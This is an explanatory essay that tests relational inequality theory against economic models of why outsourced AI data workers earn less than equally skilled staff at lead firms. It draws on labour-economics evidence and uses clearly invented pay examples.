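# Relational inequality theory and outsourced AI data workers: does working outside the lead firm lower pay regardless of skill?

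## What does relational inequality theory claim, and who are externalised workers?

Relational inequality theory is an account of why some people earn more than others. The American sociologists Donald Tomaskovic-Devey and Dustin Avent-Holt set it out in a 2014 article, *A Relational Theory of Earnings Inequality*, and a 2019 book, *Relational Inequalities*. They start by observing that money reaches most workers through organisations. A company, a hospital or a ministry takes in income, and people with some standing there divide it, partly by bargaining and partly by habit. In their account, a worker's pay depends on who else has a say over that money and how seriously they take the worker's demands. Skill is one of several things that can make those demands persuasive.

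Most economists begin with human capital theory, which holds that schooling, training and experience make a worker more productive. Employers who compete for workers must pay them roughly what they add to output, because an employer who offers less will lose them to a rival. David Autor gives a modern version in *Skills, education, and the rise of earnings inequality* (2014), where the supply of skills and the demand for them are central to explaining earnings gaps among the bottom 99 percent of people.

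Two people can do the same work equally well while one is employed by a rich technology company and the other by its contractor. If pay depends on skill, competition should bring their wages close together, apart from any extra pay for worse hours or less security. But if pay depends on a worker's standing in the organisation that receives the money, nothing raises the contractor's worker to the same wage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a good industry in which to compare these explanations, because the companies that sell it attract a great deal of money and the people who produce and check the data behind it mostly work for someone else.

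### Dividing an organisation's money

The process begins when an organisation pools its income. A software company, for example, collects subscription fees into one budget, which pays engineers, cleaners, managers and shareholders. No accounting rule determines how much of a given fee the cleaner earned. *Relational Inequality Theory*, the chapter of the 2019 book that lays out the model, describes people contending over this pool.

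People at work compete as members of categories. They sort one another into owners and employees, doctors and nurses, permanent and temporary staff, men and women, citizens and migrants, and they have expectations about what members of each category deserve. Tomaskovic-Devey and Avent-Holt expect different categories to matter in different workplaces. Citizenship may matter a lot on a building site and little in a university laboratory.

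In relational inequality theory, exploitation occurs when one group takes value that a weaker group helped to produce. Wage theft is an obvious form. A less obvious form occurs when a manager offers a migrant a lower starting salary than a native-born colleague got for the same job, because the migrant has fewer other offers and does not know the going rate. The lower salary does not change the firm's income, so someone else keeps the money the migrant did not get.

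Social closure keeps a group from getting access to the money at all. An office practises closure when it fills vacancies with friends and former classmates of its current staff, whether or not anyone intends it. So does a company that bars its temporary staff from applying for permanent posts. Tomaskovic-Devey and Avent-Holt apply the idea to trading partners as well as to people. This extension is important for outsourcing because managers who decide which work to keep in house and which to buy from a supplier are also deciding who can get access to the pool.

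Claims-making is the process of asserting a right to a share and having others accept it. The claim can be a union's demand or one employee's request for a raise, and it fails if nobody with authority treats it as legitimate. Sauer, Valet and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Distinctions and Claims-Making*, examined pay negotiation among more than 2,400 German employees. Negotiation was not possible in about four jobs out of ten. Sixty-six percent of men held a job where they could negotiate, compared with 53 percent of women, and migrants and people on temporary contracts were also less likely to be able to negotiate. Women, migrants and working-class employees who negotiated did not seem to earn more for it, whereas men who negotiated did better than men who did not.

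Pay often reflects claims that other people won or lost years earlier. The sociologist Jake Rosenfeld, in Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Jake Rosenfeld*, describes a new recruit who is told what the job pays and has little or no room to argue. By then, the figure has come to seem natural. Employers also copy one another's figures and call the result the market rate.

In Tomaskovic-Devey and Avent-Holt's model, supply and demand affect pay only indirectly. A shortage of nurses raises a nurse's pay by making a request for more money harder to refuse, so it has an effect only where the nurse can make the request and someone has the money to grant it.

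### Tilly, and the people in the queue

The theory grew mainly out of the sociologist Charles Tilly's book *Durable Inequality* (1998). Tilly wanted to explain why large inequalities so often follow paired categories, such as black and white or citizen and foreigner, when individual talent varies by degrees. He argued that these categories solve an organisational problem. People who control a valuable resource need to know whom to trust and whom to keep out, and a ready-made category gives them an easy way to decide.

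Tilly (2001), in *Past and Future Inequalities*, describes the two mechanisms that matter most, exploitation and opportunity hoarding. Exploitation happens when people who control a resource enlist others to produce value with it and then exclude them from the full value their effort added. His example is the citizens of some Swiss cantons before 1848, who drew rents and taxes from non-citizens working in neighbouring territories. Opportunity hoarding happens when a group confines the use of a resource to its own members, as merchants from a single ethnic and religious group did in the Southeast Asian spice trade. Tomaskovic-Devey and Avent-Holt keep the term exploitation but call opportunity hoarding social closure, an older term from Max Weber.

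In the same essay, Tilly compared the human capital account of inequality to a queue and the relational account to a conversation. In the queue, individuals pass a checkpoint one at a time, where a monitor scans them for skill and assigns each the matching reward. In the conversation, parties who already have a history bargain with unequal resources, and one side tends to come away with more. Tilly accepted that queues exist. Law firms, for example, compete for the top graduates of the top law schools, and he credited his own place at college to a talent for standardised tests. But he thought queues need special conditions, such as visible criteria and selection of people one by one, and that these had rarely come together before the twentieth-century firm.

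*Metatheoretical Foundations of Charles Tilly's Durable Inequality*, a sympathetic but sharp review by the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1999), argues that Tilly's theory owes more to Marx than Tilly seemed ready to acknowledge. Tilly presented his work as a bridge between Marx on exploitation and Weber on closure, but Wright found its logic much closer to Marx, since categories exist in Tilly's scheme chiefly because they stabilise exploitation. Wright still thought Tilly went well beyond Marx by bringing gender, race and nationality into the same scheme as class and by separating opportunity hoarding from exploitation. He also thought Tilly was unfair to economists, whose models do contain relations between people, including a monopolist's power to extract rent, or income above what a competitive market would allow. An economist who drops the assumption of perfect competition can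 also predict that two equally skilled people will earn different amounts, so finding such a gap in outsourcing does not by itself show that the relational theory is right.

Avent-Holt's master's thesis, *Organizational Politics and Relational Inequality* (Avent 2005), was a step from Tilly towards the present theory. It described groups inside a firm struggling over its surplus, and found in a sample of Australian organisations that both material power and social status brought some groups extra pay. He expected skilled workers to be among the groups that won extra pay, because their position in production gives them bargaining power. The later work put more weight on persuasion. Tilly had given beliefs and attitudes only a minor role, whereas the 2014 article treats how plausible a claim seems to the people who hear it as the immediate cause of what someone earns.

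### The charge of circularity

Relational models are hard to test because pay data do not directly show a worker's power. Researchers often take the pay gap between two groups, subtract the part that schooling, experience and similar traits account for, and attribute the rest to power or discrimination. But the rest also includes the effects of everything they did not measure, such as aptitude, effort or the unpleasantness of the job. If they attribute any unexplained gap to power, no result could count against that explanation.

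Tilly disliked the procedure for a different reason. He thought it let individual traits explain as much of the inequality as they could before categories were considered. He proposed first measuring the inequality that lines up with categories, then seeing how much of the rest individual traits can explain. Wright replied that researchers work with remainders because direct measures of discrimination are hard to get, and that the method implies no view about which cause matters more. Both have a point, and the order can determine the result. If nearly every insider at a company has a degree and nearly every contractor lacks one, the analysis will attribute most of the inequality between them to whichever factor is entered first.

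Claims-making is the part of the theory most open to challenge. In *The relational basis of inequality* (2010), Avent-Holt and Tomaskovic-Devey used a survey of some 600 Australian workplaces and found that categorical differences between managers and workers were associated with marked differences in pay, even after adjusting for the skill the jobs required. The survey did not record what people said to each other about wages, so they inferred the claims from the pay that the claims are supposed to explain.

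Tomaskovic-Devey and Avent-Holt, in *Bringing the firm back in, empirically this time*, answer that researchers can now observe organisations instead of assuming things about them. The main tool is linked employer-employee data, which are tax or social security records that show who works where, alongside whom, and for how much. Analysts can compare thousands of workplaces and measure the conditions that ought to give a group power, such as its share of the workforce or the type of contract it holds, separately from the group's pay. The theory predicts that the pay gap between two equally schooled groups will vary with those conditions, a pattern the human capital account would have to explain. Finding the same gap in every workplace would count against the theory.

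This makes the theory testable, and parts of it have failed. Tomaskovic-Devey and Melzer (2020), in *The organizational production of earnings inequalities, Germany 1995–2010*, followed a sample drawn from 20,000 German workplaces. Inequality rose by 56.8 percent between workplaces and by 22.7 percent within them, which fits the idea that where a person works matters more and more. They had also predicted that high-wage firms would be the most equal internally, but internal inequality was higher at both the top and the bottom of the wage range than in the middle. Sauer and colleagues answer the circularity charge more directly, because they asked employees whether they could negotiate and whether they had done so. They knew of only one earlier article in this tradition that had examined claims-making directly, so the theory's central mechanism has had the least testing.

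Comparisons between workplaces are also hard to interpret because different events can produce the same pattern of inequality. Grusky (2020), a sociologist at Stanford, shows this with a toy model of two firms in *A promising front in the war on inequality*. The paper comments on a study by Tomaskovic-Devey and colleagues, in which the share of earnings inequality lying between workplaces had risen in 12 of 14 rich countries. In one version of the model, both firms pay all their employees a premium by sharing some of their rent, then lay off their low-skilled staff and buy the same services from contractors, who pay no premium. In another version, neither firm ever paid a premium. The firms split along skill lines, so average pay diverges between workplaces, but each worker earns the same as before. The boundary of the firm lowers workers' pay only in the first version. Telling the two apart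 requires following the same job, or the same person, across that boundary.

Linked records cannot always do that. Tomaskovic-Devey and Melzer could not observe outsourcing directly, and the German social security data leave out freelancers and the self-employed, who made up about 11 percent of the labour force in 2009. The firm's boundary ought to matter most for these workers. The wider literature has a similar gap. *Organizations and Economic Inequality* observes that organisational theorists have mostly studied differences by gender and race within organisations, and seldom income inequality across a society. *Institutional Logics and Relational Inequality in UK Surgery* adds that relational inequality theory explains closure inside organisations well but is vague about how the institutions around them change the outcome. Both gaps matter when the theory is applied to a contractor's employee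 on another continent, because the comparison crosses organisations and institutional settings.

### Lead firms, intermediaries and externalised workers

In outsourced work, the lead firm buys the work, sets the standards for it and sells the final product. An intermediary, which may be a contractor, a staffing agency or an online platform, stands between the lead firm and the worker. An externalised worker contributes to the lead firm's product but has a contract with another party or is self-employed. The arrangement is widespread. *Reconceptualising Work and Employment in Complex Productive Configurations* cites an International Labour Organization estimate that more than one in five jobs are in global supply chains, and warns that responsibilities once held by a single employer become diluted when several legally separate firms make one product.

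An externalised worker can still be an insider at the outsourcing company. Someone with a permanent contract there has a boss, colleagues and perhaps a union, and can make claims on that company's income, but this income is largely whatever the lead firm agreed to pay for the service. Outsourcing also differs from offshoring, which means moving work to another country, whether inside or outside the firm. A lead firm that opens its own office in Nairobi has offshored work without outsourcing it, while hiring a contractor in its own country would be outsourcing only. Much AI data work is both outsourced and offshored, which makes it easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

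Data work means producing, labelling, checking or grading the data used to train and test AI systems. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), the study whose claim is at issue here, divides it by purpose into preparation, verification and impersonation. Preparation happens before a system is released, as when people record sentences for a voice assistant and others transcribe the recordings and mark the speaker's tone or age. Verification happens afterwards, as when someone checks whether a search engine's results fit the query. In impersonation, a person does all or part of a job that customers believe software is doing. Data work can involve many people. It took more than 50,000 to label the 14 million images in ImageNet, the collection on which modern image recognition was shown to work in 2012.

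Lead firms reach these workers in three main ways. First, outsourcing companies employ them, often in offices with supervisors and shifts. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), which several members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote, describes a shift of data labelling and content moderation towards such companies in the Global South, especially Africa. Second, online platforms offer small tasks to anyone who registers. The template is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which dates from the mid-2000s and supplied the labour for ImageNet. It treats the client and the worker as two independent businesses. Third, and more recently, expert marketplaces recruit people with professional qualifications, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write difficult questions and grade an AI model's answers.

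In practice, the distinction between platforms and conventional contractors is not always clear. Tubaro and colleagues note that Appen and Clickworker, two platforms that began as self-service marketplaces, now also hire, train and supervise teams for particular clients. They think the difference matters little for workers' basic position, because the lead firm sets the standards and priorities in both cases.

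### Two readings of one sentence

Tubaro and colleagues use relational inequality theory to explain how outsourcing affects data workers, whom they studied mainly in France, Madagascar and Venezuela. They argue that externalised workers contribute to the lead firm's profits but cannot make claims on them. They or their employers compete with many others for the work, which pushes pay down, and they bear the cost of meeting the lead firm's standards. Tubaro and colleagues therefore conclude that pay and conditions differ between workers inside and outside the lead firm, "irrespective of any differentials in skills and experience".

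Tubaro and colleagues deduce this claim in the theoretical part of their article, before presenting any data, and they say that case studies are poorly suited to testing causal hypotheses. The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that an outsider earns less than an equally skilled insider, which may be called the equal-skill reading. It could also mean that highly skilled people lose as much from being outside as anyone else does, which may be called the no-protection reading.

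Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lead firm pays image labellers $30 an hour and radiologists who check medical scans $120. If a contractor pays its labellers $20 and its radiologists $120, the equal-skill reading holds for labellers, but the no-protection reading is false because the radiologists lose nothing. If the contractor pays $20 and $80, both groups earn a third less than they would inside the lead firm, and both readings hold. The contractor's radiologists still earn four times as much as its labellers, so under the no-protection reading skill can greatly raise pay among outsiders, but it can't remove the penalty for being an outsider.

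The theory supports the equal-skill reading much better than the broader one. If standing in the organisation affects pay, people with the same skill but different standing should earn different amounts. The theory does not require skill to be useless to an outsider. Avent's thesis counted skill among the sources of power, and a specialist whom the lead firm cannot easily replace has some leverage even without being an employee. But Tubaro and colleagues lean towards the broader claim when they expect "low remunerations and poor working conditions for all data workers". They had described data work as a set of lower-level functions, and acknowledged longer and more complex tasks only as a recent development of limited added value. It is doubtful that their expectation applies to a radiologist on an expert marketplace.

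Either reading needs a measure of skill, and the theory's founders distrust the usual ones. Avent-Holt and Tomaskovic-Devey (2023), in *Skill and power at work*, argue that people judge how skilled a job is partly by the status of the workers who do it. If managers call labelling unskilled because outsiders do it, a study that compares workers with the same official skill grade will match labellers with insiders who do less skilled work, and so underestimate the pay penalty. An economist would worry that a study could instead overestimate the penalty, because lead firms may hire the more able of two people with the same diploma. Part of the pay gap would then reflect a difference in ability.

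## How could moving a job outside a firm lower its pay when the worker's skill is unchanged?

Economists deal with differences in ability by watching the same people at more than one employer. A labeller who is quicker than her diploma suggests takes that advantage with her when she changes jobs, so it can't explain a change in her pay on the day she moves. Abowd and colleagues built a regression on this idea in 1999, and Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026), in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, set out the version now in common use. Without its minor terms it reads:

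*log pay = worker effect + firm effect*

The equation uses the logarithm of pay because equal differences in logarithms correspond to equal percentage differences in pay. The worker effect is a fixed number for each person and covers everything she carries from job to job, such as schooling, talent and drive. The firm effect is a fixed number for each employer. It measures how much more or less that employer pays than others would pay the same person, so it is the firm wage premium in logarithmic form. The full regression also has terms for things that change over time, such as general wage growth, and an error term for whatever is left.

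If the equal-skill reading is right, lead firms should have higher firm effects than the intermediaries they hire. The regression is less useful for testing the no-protection reading because it gives each employer a single firm effect for its whole staff. It therefore assumes that a radiologist and a labeller gain or lose the same percentage of pay when they move between the same two employers. To test whether skill protects outsiders, researchers have to estimate the firm effect separately for different kinds of worker.

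### From the firm's profits to the janitor's wage

A firm needs surplus income, or rent, to keep paying more than its competitors. *What's Behind the Increase in Inequality?* (Appelbaum, 2017) lists sources of this rent, including a lack of rivals, patents and dominant online platforms. Employees can get a share of it because they can strike, work less hard or leave with what they know, and because managers dislike refusing people they see every day.

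Firms do not share rents equally among their workers. Equitable Growth's *Research finds the domestic outsourcing of jobs leads to declining U.S. job* reports Patrick Kline and colleagues' finding that American firms pass some of their patent profits on to workers, but disproportionately to the highest earners. If rents mostly go to the highest earners, a janitor or a labeller would have little to lose by leaving the payroll.

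Comparisons between colleagues can raise the pay of a firm's lower-paid workers. In Equitable Growth's *In conversation with David Weil*, Weil, an economist who headed the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division under President Obama, gives the example of a janitor at a General Motors plant. The janitor knows what people on the assembly line earn, and this tends to raise the janitor's own pay. Cobb's *How Firms Shape Income Inequality* explains that many large employers made such comparisons official. They scored each job for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions and based its wage on the score, largely to keep pay differences within the firm acceptable to staff. Cobb cites research in which the pay premium at firms with such systems was larger for low-skilled workers than for high-skilled ones.

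This seems to conflict with the patent research. The workers who receive the largest premium have the most to lose from outsourcing. If those are low-skilled staff, skill does offer some protection, but the patent research suggests that the best-paid staff collect most of the rents. Both findings could be right, since Kline and colleagues followed the proceeds of new patents while Cobb describes the settled pay structure of large firms. We therefore can't determine from the mechanism alone which workers lose more.

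### Paying a price instead of a wage

Weil's book *The Fissured Workplace* (2014) is the best-known account of what happens when firms move such jobs outside. He describes how companies, under pressure from investors, keep the few activities they think create most of their value and shed the rest. They usually begin with payroll or information technology and later shed work much closer to the main business. They still control this work through detailed standards, franchise agreements and monitoring. In the 1980s, for example, hotel chains stopped owning hotels and became managers of brands. The owners of the buildings hired management companies, which hired staffing agencies, so a room cleaner can be three contracts away from the hotel brand.

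When a firm outsources cleaning, it pays a contractor for the service instead of paying wages to cleaners. Times Higher Education's review of *The Fissured Workplace* describes this as turning the social side of wage setting into a pricing problem. A manager who would find it awkward to pay two janitors different wages can easily accept two different bids.

Weil also sees outsourcing as a way around a problem that monopsony creates for employers. A firm with few competitors for its workers could hire some of them at low wages, but fairness norms lead it to pay everyone in the same job the same wage. If it has to offer a higher wage to hire one more janitor, it must also raise the wages of all the others. A firm that buys cleaning from several contractors can pay a higher price at one site without paying it everywhere.

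Nickerson and Zenger (2008) argue in *Envy, comparison costs, and the economic theory of the firm* that pay comparisons among colleagues help explain why firms do not do everything in house. People who think a colleague's higher pay is unfair may put in less effort, and a firm can weaken the comparison by moving one of them outside the firm.

Obloj and Zenger (2015), in *Incentives, Social Comparison Costs, and the Proximity of Envy's Object*, tested whether distance weakens social comparison, using a bank that held a prize tournament among its outlets. Some outlets competed in groups where winning was easier. Other outlets were less productive when these luckier peers were close to them socially, geographically or in the bank's structure than when they were far away. The study supports the idea that comparisons fade with distance, but it doesn't show that wages drop at the firm's boundary,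 because all the outlets belonged to one bank and the outcome was productivity, not pay.

Gola (2024), in *The Pond Dilemma with Heterogeneous Relative Concerns*, turned the argument into a formal model in which people care about their own wage and how it compares with a co-worker's. A low-skilled worker who dislikes earning less than a highly skilled teammate needs extra pay to stay on the team. Outsourcing weakens the comparison, which reduces the need for extra pay. The lower wage is therefore not entirely a loss to the worker, because some of the lost pay was compensation for a discomfort the worker no longer feels. The model also implies that firms outsource more when technology raises the productivity of skilled workers relative to everyone else, because comparisons inside firms then become more costly.

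Contractors have to bid against each other, and labour is usually their main cost, so they are under pressure to pay less than the old wage, though they could in principle keep paying it. *Domestic Outsourcing, Rent Seeking, and Increasing Inequality* (Appelbaum, 2017) argues that the companies with the most market power, money or patents capture most of the value that a network of firms produces, while workers at the weakest firms lose the most pay and security. Their employers have little to share, and the workers have no recognised claim on the lead firm.

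Much of the earlier writing on data work blamed the workers' disadvantage on their lack of an employment contract. Tubaro and colleagues blame it on this missing claim instead, so they expect both freelancers and a contractor's salaried staff to be disadvantaged.

### The same person on two payrolls

Economists often write the division of rents between an employer and a worker like this:

*pay = outside option + bargaining share × surplus per worker*

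The outside option is what the worker could earn elsewhere. The surplus per worker is what her work is worth to her employer minus her outside option, so it measures what the two together gain if she stays. The bargaining share is the fraction of the surplus that she gets. Her pay ranges from her outside option, when the share is zero, to the full value of her work, when the share is one.

In this invented example, a labeller at a software company could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. Her work is worth $45 an hour to the company, so the surplus is $30. Staff there get 30 percent of the surplus, so she earns $15 + 0.3 × $30 = $24 an hour.

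The company then moves her job to a contractor, where she labels the same images to the same standard. The company pays the contractor $21 for each hour of labelling, and the contractor spends $3 of that on recruitment and supervision. Her work is now worth $18 to her employer, and the surplus is $3. Even if she still gets 30 percent of the surplus, she earns $15 + 0.3 × $3 = $15.90, about a third less than the $24 she earned before. In the wage regression, her worker effect is unchanged, and the two employers' firm effects differ by ln(24) − ln(15.90), or about 0.41.

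She has lost $8.10 an hour. The lead firm gains $3 of it, because it used to pay $24 for the work and now pays $21. The contractor's costs take another $3, and the remaining $2.10 is the contractor's profit. If rival contractors bid the price down to $18, only $15 will remain after costs and she will earn her outside option. A stronger union at the contractor could not help her much then, because there would be no surplus to divide.

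A radiologist who could earn $100 elsewhere would see pay fall from $109 to $100.90 if the surplus were again $30 inside the lead firm and $3 outside it. The loss is $8.10, the same as the labeller's, but it is only 7 percent of the radiologist's pay. For the radiologist to lose a third, as the labeller did, the surplus would have to be $200 inside and $20 outside. Skill therefore protects an outsider by raising the outside option, unless the rents that insiders receive grow in proportion to their skill. The view that skill gives no protection depends on rents growing this way, and the patent research gives some reason to think they could at innovative firms.

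### Powerful buyers and their suppliers

In the example, the labeller's pay falls because the lead firm pays the contractor a low price. The sociologist Nathan Wilmers tested that link in *Wage Stagnation and Buyer Power* (2018). Wage records seldom identify a company's buyers, so he used corporate disclosures. Since 1978, the United States has required publicly traded companies to report sales to any buyer that accounts for 10 percent or more of their revenue.

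Wilmers summarises the results in Equitable Growth's *The links between stagnating wages and buyer power in U.S. supply chains*. The average publicly traded manufacturer got more than 25 percent of its revenue from such large buyers in 2014, up from 10 percent in the early 1980s. When a supplier's reliance on them rose by 10 percent, its wages fell by 1.2 percent, after adjusting for productivity, bargaining within the firm and other market influences. Wilmers estimates that growing buyer power accounts for about a tenth of the wage stagnation at publicly traded companies since the 1970s.

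A struggling supplier might cut wages and also rely more on one big customer, without the customer causing the cuts. Wilmers therefore looked at mergers between buyers, which their suppliers do not choose, and found that wages fell after those too. This is good evidence that a buyer's power affects its suppliers' wage bills, but weaker evidence about individual workers' pay, because he followed companies, and a supplier under pressure may replace experienced staff with lower-paid recruits. Most of the employees had presumably never worked for the buyer either, so the study doesn't show what happens to someone's pay when a firm outsources their job.

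Wilmers thinks large buyers lower wages partly by reducing the profits that suppliers would otherwise share with their workers, and partly because buyers never have to deal directly with those workers. He found that wages fell further the longer a buyer and supplier had dealt with each other, which he reads as a sign of social distance. Ordinary bargaining could produce the same pattern, since a supplier organised around one customer finds it harder to leave each year.

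One of his cases fits the social account better. Farris Fashion, a shirt maker in Arkansas, eventually sold everything it made to Walmart. When a union tried to organise the factory in 1990, the owner told the workers that Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, would not buy union-made goods. Walmart's wishes affected whether workers could make a claim at all, as well as how much money there was to claim.

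*The Dependency Structure of Bad Jobs* extends the argument from companies to whole industries. An industry that depends on powerful buyers or suppliers keeps less surplus, so it has less to share with its workers.

### Bargaining power or legitimacy

Sociologists and economists both expect an outsourced worker to lose rents, and some sociologists define exploitation in terms of rent. In *Toward a Sounder Basis for Class Analysis*, for example, Sørensen bases exploitation on rights to assets that produce rent, because the owners of these assets gain at the expense of people who have none.

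The two accounts describe the same pay differently. Weil thinks outsourcing pushes pay down towards the worker's marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to output. On his account, the outsourced worker earns roughly the market rate, and the lead firm's own employee earns a bonus on top of it. Tomaskovic-Devey and Avent-Holt would be more inclined to call the outsourced worker exploited.

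A bigger disagreement is over what determines the bargaining share. In most economic models, it depends on how well each side could manage without the other. *Relational Inequality Theory* adds status as a factor, so two workers who are equally hard to replace may get different shares.

Basu, Chau and Soundararajan (2019), in *Wage Fairness in a Subcontracted Labor Market*, put something close to legitimacy into an economic model. Workers in it have an idea of a fair wage:

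*fair wage = β × value of the work + (1 − β) × reservation wage*

The reservation wage is the same as the outside option. The parameter β (beta), a number between zero and one, measures how strongly workers feel that pay should reflect what they produce. If workers earn less than the fair wage, they reduce their effort in proportion, so an employer who hires them directly does best by paying the fair wage. Rearranging the fair-wage formula gives the outside option plus β times the surplus. This has the same form as the bargaining formula, but the share here reflects workers' sense of fairness.

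Workers employed by a subcontractor have to decide whose income to measure their pay against. If the labeller in the invented example considers only what her work is worth to the contractor, a wage of $15.90 seems fair to her. If she considers what it is worth to the lead firm, the fair wage is $24, which is more than the contractor can afford. Basu and colleagues allow any mixture of the two comparisons. The more workers measure their pay against the contractor's income, the less they think they deserve and the more attractive outsourcing becomes.

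In most versions of the model, workers earn less than even this reduced fair wage. The lead firm sets the price and the contractor sets the wage, so neither fully accounts for the effect of low morale on the work. Basu and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not test them on data.

Because the two formulas have the same form, researchers cannot tell from a pay gap whether the outsider lost bargaining power or legitimacy. They need a case in which only one of these changes. If a campaign convinced a lead firm's own staff that the company owed something to its contractors' workers, and those workers' pay then rose although they were as easy to replace as before, that would support the relational account. This could happen if, as Gartenberg and Zenger argue, employees judge a firm's outsourcing choices against the purpose and standards of justice it professes. An economist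 could answer that discontented staff threaten the firm, which is a form of bargaining power. If bargaining power includes everything that would make refusing higher pay harmful to the firm, the two sides disagree largely about terminology.

### Rival explanations

Some explanations of the pay gap do not involve lost rents. The simplest is that lead firms employ more capable people than the records show.

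Another explanation is that outsiders accept lower pay in return for flexibility. A freelancer who labels images at home in the evenings may prefer that to a better-paid job with fixed hours. But this can explain low pay only among people who wanted the arrangement. Cobb points out that many part-time and temporary workers did not choose to work that way. A labeller working fixed shifts in a contractor's office also gets no flexibility in return for her lower pay.

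Contractors may also be better at the work. A company that only labels images can spread the cost of training and software over many clients, and may charge less without paying workers less. Weil accepts that specialisation is not inherently wrong. Cobb notes that some highly skilled contract workers benefit from it, although most contract workers are in low- or middle-wage jobs.

Monopsony is harder to separate from the relational account. In *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?*, Luparello (2025) studied Indian vehicle and engine plants, which employ both permanent workers and temporary workers hired through contractors. The temporary workers have similar qualifications and do comparable tasks but earn much less and have no right to unionise. Using 440 annual observations of plants between 2002 and 2020, Luparello estimated that employers kept 40 percent of what a temporary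 worker added to revenue, compared with 10 percent for a permanent worker.

These figures depend on a model in which plants set temporary workers' pay themselves but negotiate permanent workers' pay with a union. When Luparello assumed that plants set both, their share of a permanent worker's value was 30 percent, falling to 20 percent over the period. This assumption narrows the gap but does not close it. One could read the gap as monopsony, which unions limit for permanent staff, or as two categories of worker having unequal claims on the same plant. If monopsony is the cause, temporary workers' pay should rise when more plants compete to hire them, even if they remain outsiders. If they earn less because they lack a recognised claim, their pay should rise once the plant or the union recognises them, even if no new employer arrives.

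### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about a job that moves out of a lead firm and back again.

| Explanation | Same worker moves to a contractor | Same worker returns to the lead firm | Pay gap should be largest where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost rents and claims | Pay falls | Pay rises | The lead firm shares large rents with its staff |
| Unmeasured skill | No change | No change | Lead firms select hardest for ability |
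| Flexibility | Pay falls only if she gains control over her hours | Pay rises only if she loses that control | Outsiders choose when and how much to work |
| Specialisation | No fall, and perhaps a rise | No rise, and perhaps a fall | No gap expected at equal skill |
| Monopsony | Depends on how many buyers she can now turn to | Depends on the same thing | Workers have few other buyers |

Following one worker across the boundary between a lead firm and a contractor is difficult. Researchers usually estimate firm effects from all moves between all employers at once, so the estimated difference between the two firms reflects both direct moves between them and chains of moves through other employers. For example, one person may have gone from the lead firm to a bank, and another from the bank to the contractor.

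Huang and colleagues examined these chains in Italian records from the Veneto region for 1999 and 2001. When two firms were compared, chains that passed through at least one firm outside their industries carried an average of 90.3 percent of the weight. Different chains also gave different results. The researchers concluded that firm effects in these data do not accurately describe the pay changes that come with a move, let alone explain what causes them. Direct comparisons of the same job inside and outside a firm avoid much of this problem, and records from Germany and Argentina have made some such comparisons possible.

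The reason for the move also matters, because someone who chooses to leave a lead firm for a contractor may have wanted shorter hours or been about to lose her job, and either could explain lower pay. Workers have much less choice when a company outsources their whole department. Researchers can then compare their pay with that of colleagues whose jobs stayed in house, to see whether trouble at the company was lowering everyone's pay. If the company later brings the work back, researchers can also check whether pay rises again, but they need to follow the same people because the company might rehire only the best of them.

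None of this tests the no-protection reading unless the study covers workers at different levels of skill. It should compare the percentage of pay that each skill group loses on moving from similar lead firms to similar contractors. *Exploitation in rent systems* (2026), a study of a franchise network, argues that working conditions depend on an organisation's position in the network as well as a person's position in the workplace. If so, a specialist at a strong intermediary may keep more of their pay than a specialist at a weak one.

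Country has to stay constant as well, because moving a job abroad changes the worker's outside option. Suppose the invented software company had kept its labelling in house but opened its own office in a country where an equally skilled labeller could earn only $3 an hour elsewhere. Her work would still be worth $45 an hour, and with a 30 percent share she would earn $3 + 0.3 × $42 = $15.60. That is almost exactly what the contractor paid at home, even though she is an insider with a full claim on the lead firm's rents. Comparing a labeller employed by an American company in California with one employed by its contractor in Kenya would mix the two effects, so we couldn't tell how much of the pay gap came from working outside the lead firm.

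## What happens to pay when the same job is outsourced or brought back in house?

In 2005, the carmaker Daimler moved several of its staff canteens into a separate subsidiary and later sold parts of it to catering companies. Most of the canteen staff kept working in the same places, but for a different employer.

Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2015), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure*, searched German social security records from 1975 to 2009 for transfers like this. The records do not identify outsourcing, so they looked for groups of ten or more workers who moved together from one establishment to another between one year and the next. The new employer had to be a contractor in food services, cleaning, security or logistics. The old employer had to have at least 50 employees and stay in operation after the group left, which excludes closures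 and mass layoffs. From the mid-1990s they found about 60 to 80 transfers a year.

The study paired each transferred worker with someone in the same occupation and industry whose job had stayed in house and who had similar earlier pay, length of service and size of employer. The two groups' earnings rose together until the transfer. Within three years of it, the transferred workers were earning about €1,700 a year less than the others, or about 10 percent. Both groups worked the same number of days a year, so the gap came from lower daily pay.

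The transferred workers' pay fell behind gradually, dipping slightly at first and then lagging as the comparison group's pay kept rising. After ten years, they were about 10 percent behind, and those who still held the transferred job were about 15 percent behind. The 10 percent figure includes people who had left the contractor, some of them probably for better pay.

Goldschmidt and Schmieder also estimated the firm wage premium at both employers. It was about 10 percent lower at the contractors, which is enough to account for the whole loss. Unmeasured skill can't explain the loss, because the same people earned less for essentially the same work. Huang and colleagues' doubts about firm effects apply to the explanation for the fall in pay, but the records show the fall directly. The difference in losses by establishment size is further evidence that the workers lost rents. Five years after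 the transfer, workers from the largest quarter of establishments had lost about 14 percent, compared with 8 percent for those from the smallest quarter.

The fall in the premium doesn't show whether the workers lost bargaining power or legitimacy, but German labour institutions suggest that lost bargaining power explains at least part of it. Only about 6 percent of the contractors had a works council, the elected body that represents staff in German workplaces, and a contractor's staff usually weren't covered by the old employer's union agreement.

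Goldschmidt and Schmieder also estimated each establishment's pay premium separately for cleaners, guards, cooks and logistics workers and for everyone else. The two premiums were nearly the same in percentage terms, which suggests that firms don't share rents mainly with their best-paid staff. An establishment that paid its other staff 10 percent more than its competitors did also paid its cleaners about 10 percent more. If that holds generally, skilled and unskilled employees have a similar percentage of their pay to lose when they leave a high-paying firm. Whether skilled workers do lose it depends on what their contractors pay, which the German transfers can't show because they covered only service jobs.

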